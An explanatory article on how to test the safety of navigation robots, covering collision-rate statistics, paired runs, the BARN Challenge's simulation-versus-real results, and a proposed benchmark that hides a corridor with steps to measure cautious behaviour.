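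To compare planners properly, testers run each one at several settings and plot its collision rate against its average time (or average number of scans, if sensing takes most of the time). One planner is better if its curve is lower throughout. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much extra time is acceptable to avoid a collision.

A curve can also show where more caution does not lower the success rate. Pham and colleagues built a software guard that blocks forward steps likely to cause contact and turns the agent towards open floor. With sliding off, they tested the guard on the ETP-R1 agent with safety margins from 2 to 20 cm. The success rate stayed between 57% and 59%, but the share of runs that reached the goal without contact rose from 34% at 2 cm to about 47% at 10 cm, then levelled off. At 5 cm, the margin they had fixed before the test, the share was 39%.

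### Paired runs, new maps and matched settings

Some routes are much harder than others, so a planner can score better just by getting easier ones. Paired runs prevent this by giving both planners the same start, goal and obstacles. Korchi and Waga also match the sensor noise, so both planners get the same error if they scan the same cell on the same scan number.

Pairing also makes a test more precise. The 5 cm guard turned 173 of ETP-R1's failures into successes and 46 of its successes into failures, a net gain of 6.9 percentage points over 1,839 runs, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the two versions had run on separate sets of routes, the margin would have been about 3.2 points, and matching the paired precision would have taken roughly four times as many runs.

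Testers should also choose a planner's settings on one group of maps and test the planner on another, because settings can fit the quirks of particular maps. Even new maps may not be varied enough. Korchi and Waga chose their four-scan rule on six maps, and it had no collisions on the first 18 test maps but two on the 12 they added later.

When two rules are compared, the rest of the planner also has to match. Korchi and Waga first tested their sequential gate and their four-scan rule with different risk weights for choosing routes, so part of the gate's advantage could have come from its routes. The advantage barely changed when they made the weights equal, although they designed this check after seeing the first results and ran it on the same missions.

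### What zero collisions shows

If the true collision rate is r, the chance that n independent runs all pass without a collision is (1 − r)ⁿ. When no collisions occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

| Runs without a collision | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 324 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
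| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The four-scan rule had no collisions in 324 missions, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.9%. It had two collisions in the next 216 missions, a rate of 0.9%.

To claim a collision rate below one in 10,000 runs, a team needs about 30,000 runs without a collision, or about 47,000 runs if one collision occurs. At its usual speed, the hospital robot would take 39 days of non-stop driving to cover the 100 m route 30,000 times.

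Those 30,000 trips would still say little about other routes, because runs on the same map are not independent. If a building has a glass door that the robot can't detect, the robot may hit it on every trip that passes it, while a thousand trips in a building without glass doors will never reveal the problem. With m runs per map, a common approximation is:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

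Here ρ measures how similar outcomes on the same map are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Korchi and Waga's 324 missions consist of 18 on each of 18 maps. If ρ is 0.1, these missions are equivalent to 120 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.9% to 2.5%. The limit reaches 15% if ρ is 1, because the missions are then equivalent to only 18 independent runs.

ρ can't be estimated from a record without collisions, since every outcome is the same. Korchi and Waga estimate uncertainty by resampling whole maps, but note that this can give an interval of zero width when there are no collisions. New maps therefore add more evidence than repeated runs on old ones.

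### BARN, in simulation and on the floor

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, held each year at the robotics conference ICRA, tests the same software in simulation and on a real robot. A small four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a top speed of 2 m/s has to cross a field of obstacles, sometimes with only a few centimetres of clearance. Organisers publish 300 simulated courses for practice and score teams on ten runs of each of 50 private courses.

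A run scores 0 if the robot hits anything or fails to arrive. Otherwise, the score is:

ideal time / actual time

The ideal time assumes the shortest route at top speed. The formula counts any actual time below twice the ideal as twice the ideal, and any time above eight times the ideal as eight times. The maximum score is therefore 0.5, and finishing in less than twice the ideal time does not raise the score, which removes one reason to take risks. The formula still undervalues caution. A robot that takes twice the ideal time and crashes in one run in ten averages 0.45, while one that takes 2.5 times the ideal time and never crashes scores 0.40.

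Because crashing and getting stuck both score 0, the total score can also hide a difference in safety. On the 300 public courses, *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports collisions in 3.00% of runs for its own method and 6.67% for an earlier one, but the two methods' scores, 0.4313 and 0.4200, differ by less than 3%.

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) reports on the fifth and latest edition of the competition, held in Vienna in June 2026. Seventeen teams entered the simulated round, and four competed on the real robot, on three courses made of cardboard boxes.

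| Team | Simulation score (maximum 0.5) | Real trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 of 9 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 of 9 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 of 9 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 of 9 |

A team could thus score within 4% of the maximum in simulation and still fail every real trial. Each team also had one attempt per course before it could adjust its software, and only one of these 12 attempts succeeded. A robot entering an unfamiliar corridor is in the same position, because nobody has tuned its software for that corridor.

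The real trials also make the robots look more reliable than they were. On each course, only the fastest three of five timed trials counted, so a robot could fail twice without penalty. If we include the discarded and untuned attempts, IN2BOT and EW-Glab each succeeded in 7 of 18. Some of the failures were bad luck, as wireless interference kept EW-Glab from connecting to the robot for most of its time on the third course.

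In 2025, the rankings from the two rounds differed even more. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues' identically titled report on that edition, the team that came seventh in simulation won on the real robot, with 7 successes out of 9. The rules allowed the robot to graze a box as long as the box didn't move, and the winner did so several times.

*ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* (2026) lists the results of all five editions of the competition. The 2023 winner succeeded in all nine real trials, although its simulation score of 0.4641 was lower than that of any other team in the table except Team Robo. Simulation scores have risen since then, but real success rates haven't. The organisers made the 2026 courses longer and tighter, so these results don't show that the robots have got worse.

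### Simulators, real robots and fleets

Simulation is the only cheap way to do 30,000 runs, and it lets testers place steps in a corridor without breaking a robot. But a simulated robot can fail only in ways that the simulator includes. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested this by simulating a humanoid robot's movement in two ways. With idealised movement, one navigation model reached the goal in 21.3% of runs and never fell. With a realistic walking controller, the same model reached the goal in 13.5% of runs and fell in 25.7%. The team had already removed every route with stairs because the controller couldn't handle them reliably, so even the more realistic test doesn't show how a robot would handle the hospital's steps.

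Real trials reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. In 31 trials with a four-legged robot, Zhou and colleagues found that the model could turn the robot too early in a doorway and wedge its rear, which extends behind the camera. But a few dozen trials are too few to measure how often a rare failure happens, since even 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 10%.

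Fleet records can cover enough trips. A fleet of 100 hospital robots making 20 trips a day each would reach 30,000 in 15 days, among real patients and misplaced beds. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes studies of robots deployed in public places as a complement to competitions. Fleets also expose failures that involve many machines at once. Testing a single car would not have shown the backlog of requests that built up during the San Francisco power cut.

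If a fleet's 100 robots all work in five hospitals, their records cover only five buildings. A software update can also change the collision rate, so earlier trips may be poor evidence of how the new version performs. The company running the fleet usually decides what to record, and needless detours are especially likely to be missing. To estimate how common these are, a hospital could pick a random sample of the places its robots avoided and send someone to check whether they were clear.

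Each kind of evidence is best used to check the others. If a simulator predicts a collision in 1% of trips and the real robot collides in 3 of its first 30, the simulator is probably wrong, and running more simulations won't correct the error.

### Rewarding a correct refusal

Every BARN course has a way through, and every R2R-CE instruction leads to a place the agent can reach. Korchi and Waga used only missions with reachable goals. In all three tests, a robot that refuses to continue always fails, even if it had good reason to stop.

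VLN-NF rewards agents for correctly reporting that an object is missing. Su and colleagues took instructions to find an object in a certain room and wrote a second version of each that names a plausible object that isn't there. The agent starts from the same place in both versions and must either find the object or report it missing. The test set has 718 such pairs in ten buildings that the agents didn't train on.

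The score is designed to stop agents from reporting "not found" without looking. It is the product of five factors: whether the agent reached the room, whether its answer was right, the share of the room's objects it saw, a penalty for a search much longer than a reference path, and a penalty for one much shorter. An agent that gives the right answer after seeing half the objects and walking half the reference path scores 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best system scored 6.1 and an existing navigation agent scored 4.2.

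VLN-NF, though, tests whether the agent refuses when an object is missing, and the agent can always enter the room safely to look for it. None of these benchmarks deliberately varies how much of the map the robot has. The text maps in *Before We Trust Them* include unknown cells, but those cells have no hidden contents.

BARN once varied map coverage by accident, when a 2025 course offered several routes through a dense patch of boxes. Robots that took one route saw that a gap was a dead end, but those that took another didn't, so the gap stayed open on their maps. One of them later turned back towards it and got stuck. The organisers considered this unfair and planned to use courses with a single path from then on. That makes sense for a contest in steering through tight gaps, but it removes the unverified gaps that a test of caution needs.

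### A test with a blanked-out region

A test of caution should give the robot the same task several times and change only what it doesn't know. For the hospital robot, it could work like this:

1. Build a simulated floor with a 40 m corridor and a 100 m detour, and delete the corridor from the robot's map.
2. Make two versions that look identical from the junction. In one the corridor is clear, and in the other it has steps going down after 30 m.
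3. Mark a line across the corridor just before the place where the steps begin, in the same position in both versions.
4. Run both versions with the same noise. Record whether the robot crosses the line, how long the trip takes, and whether it looks first, takes the detour, or stops and asks.
5. Repeat the pair in many different buildings and at several caution settings.

The line matters because driving slowly into the corridor and stopping short of the steps is a good way to gather evidence, and the test shouldn't count it as an error. These invented results show what the pairs would reveal:

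| Robot | Crosses the line when the corridor is clear | Crosses the line when there are steps |
|---|---|---|
| Treats unknown space as free and can't detect drops | 100% | 100% |
| Treats unknown space as blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the floor as it goes | 95% | 2% |

The first two robots have opposite defaults, but neither distinguishes a safe corridor from a dangerous one. The gap between the two columns measures how well a robot uses evidence. Changing a robot's caution setting shows how much extra time each reduction in dangerous crossings takes.

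The pairs also help check the test itself. Until the robot has seen past the junction, it should behave the same way in both versions. If it chooses the detour more often when there are steps, information about the hidden corridor is probably reaching the planner.

Half the corridors in this test are dangerous, far more than in a real hospital, so testers should report the two columns separately. Each hospital can then weight them by how common steps are in its own buildings. Testers should also avoid telling developers the proportion, because a team could tune its robot to match. To show that a robot crosses the line in fewer than 1% of dangerous corridors, they would need to test it in about 300 different buildings with steps and observe no crossings.

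Three changes would extend the test to other cases where caution matters. Marking the corridor as free on an old map, instead of deleting it, would test whether the robot relies on outdated data. Closing the detour would test whether it stops following its rule when no other route is left. In that version, stopping before the steps and reporting them should count as a success. Putting a glass door across the corridor would create uncertainty that more scans can't resolve, so the test could measure how long the robot keeps scanning before it asks someone.
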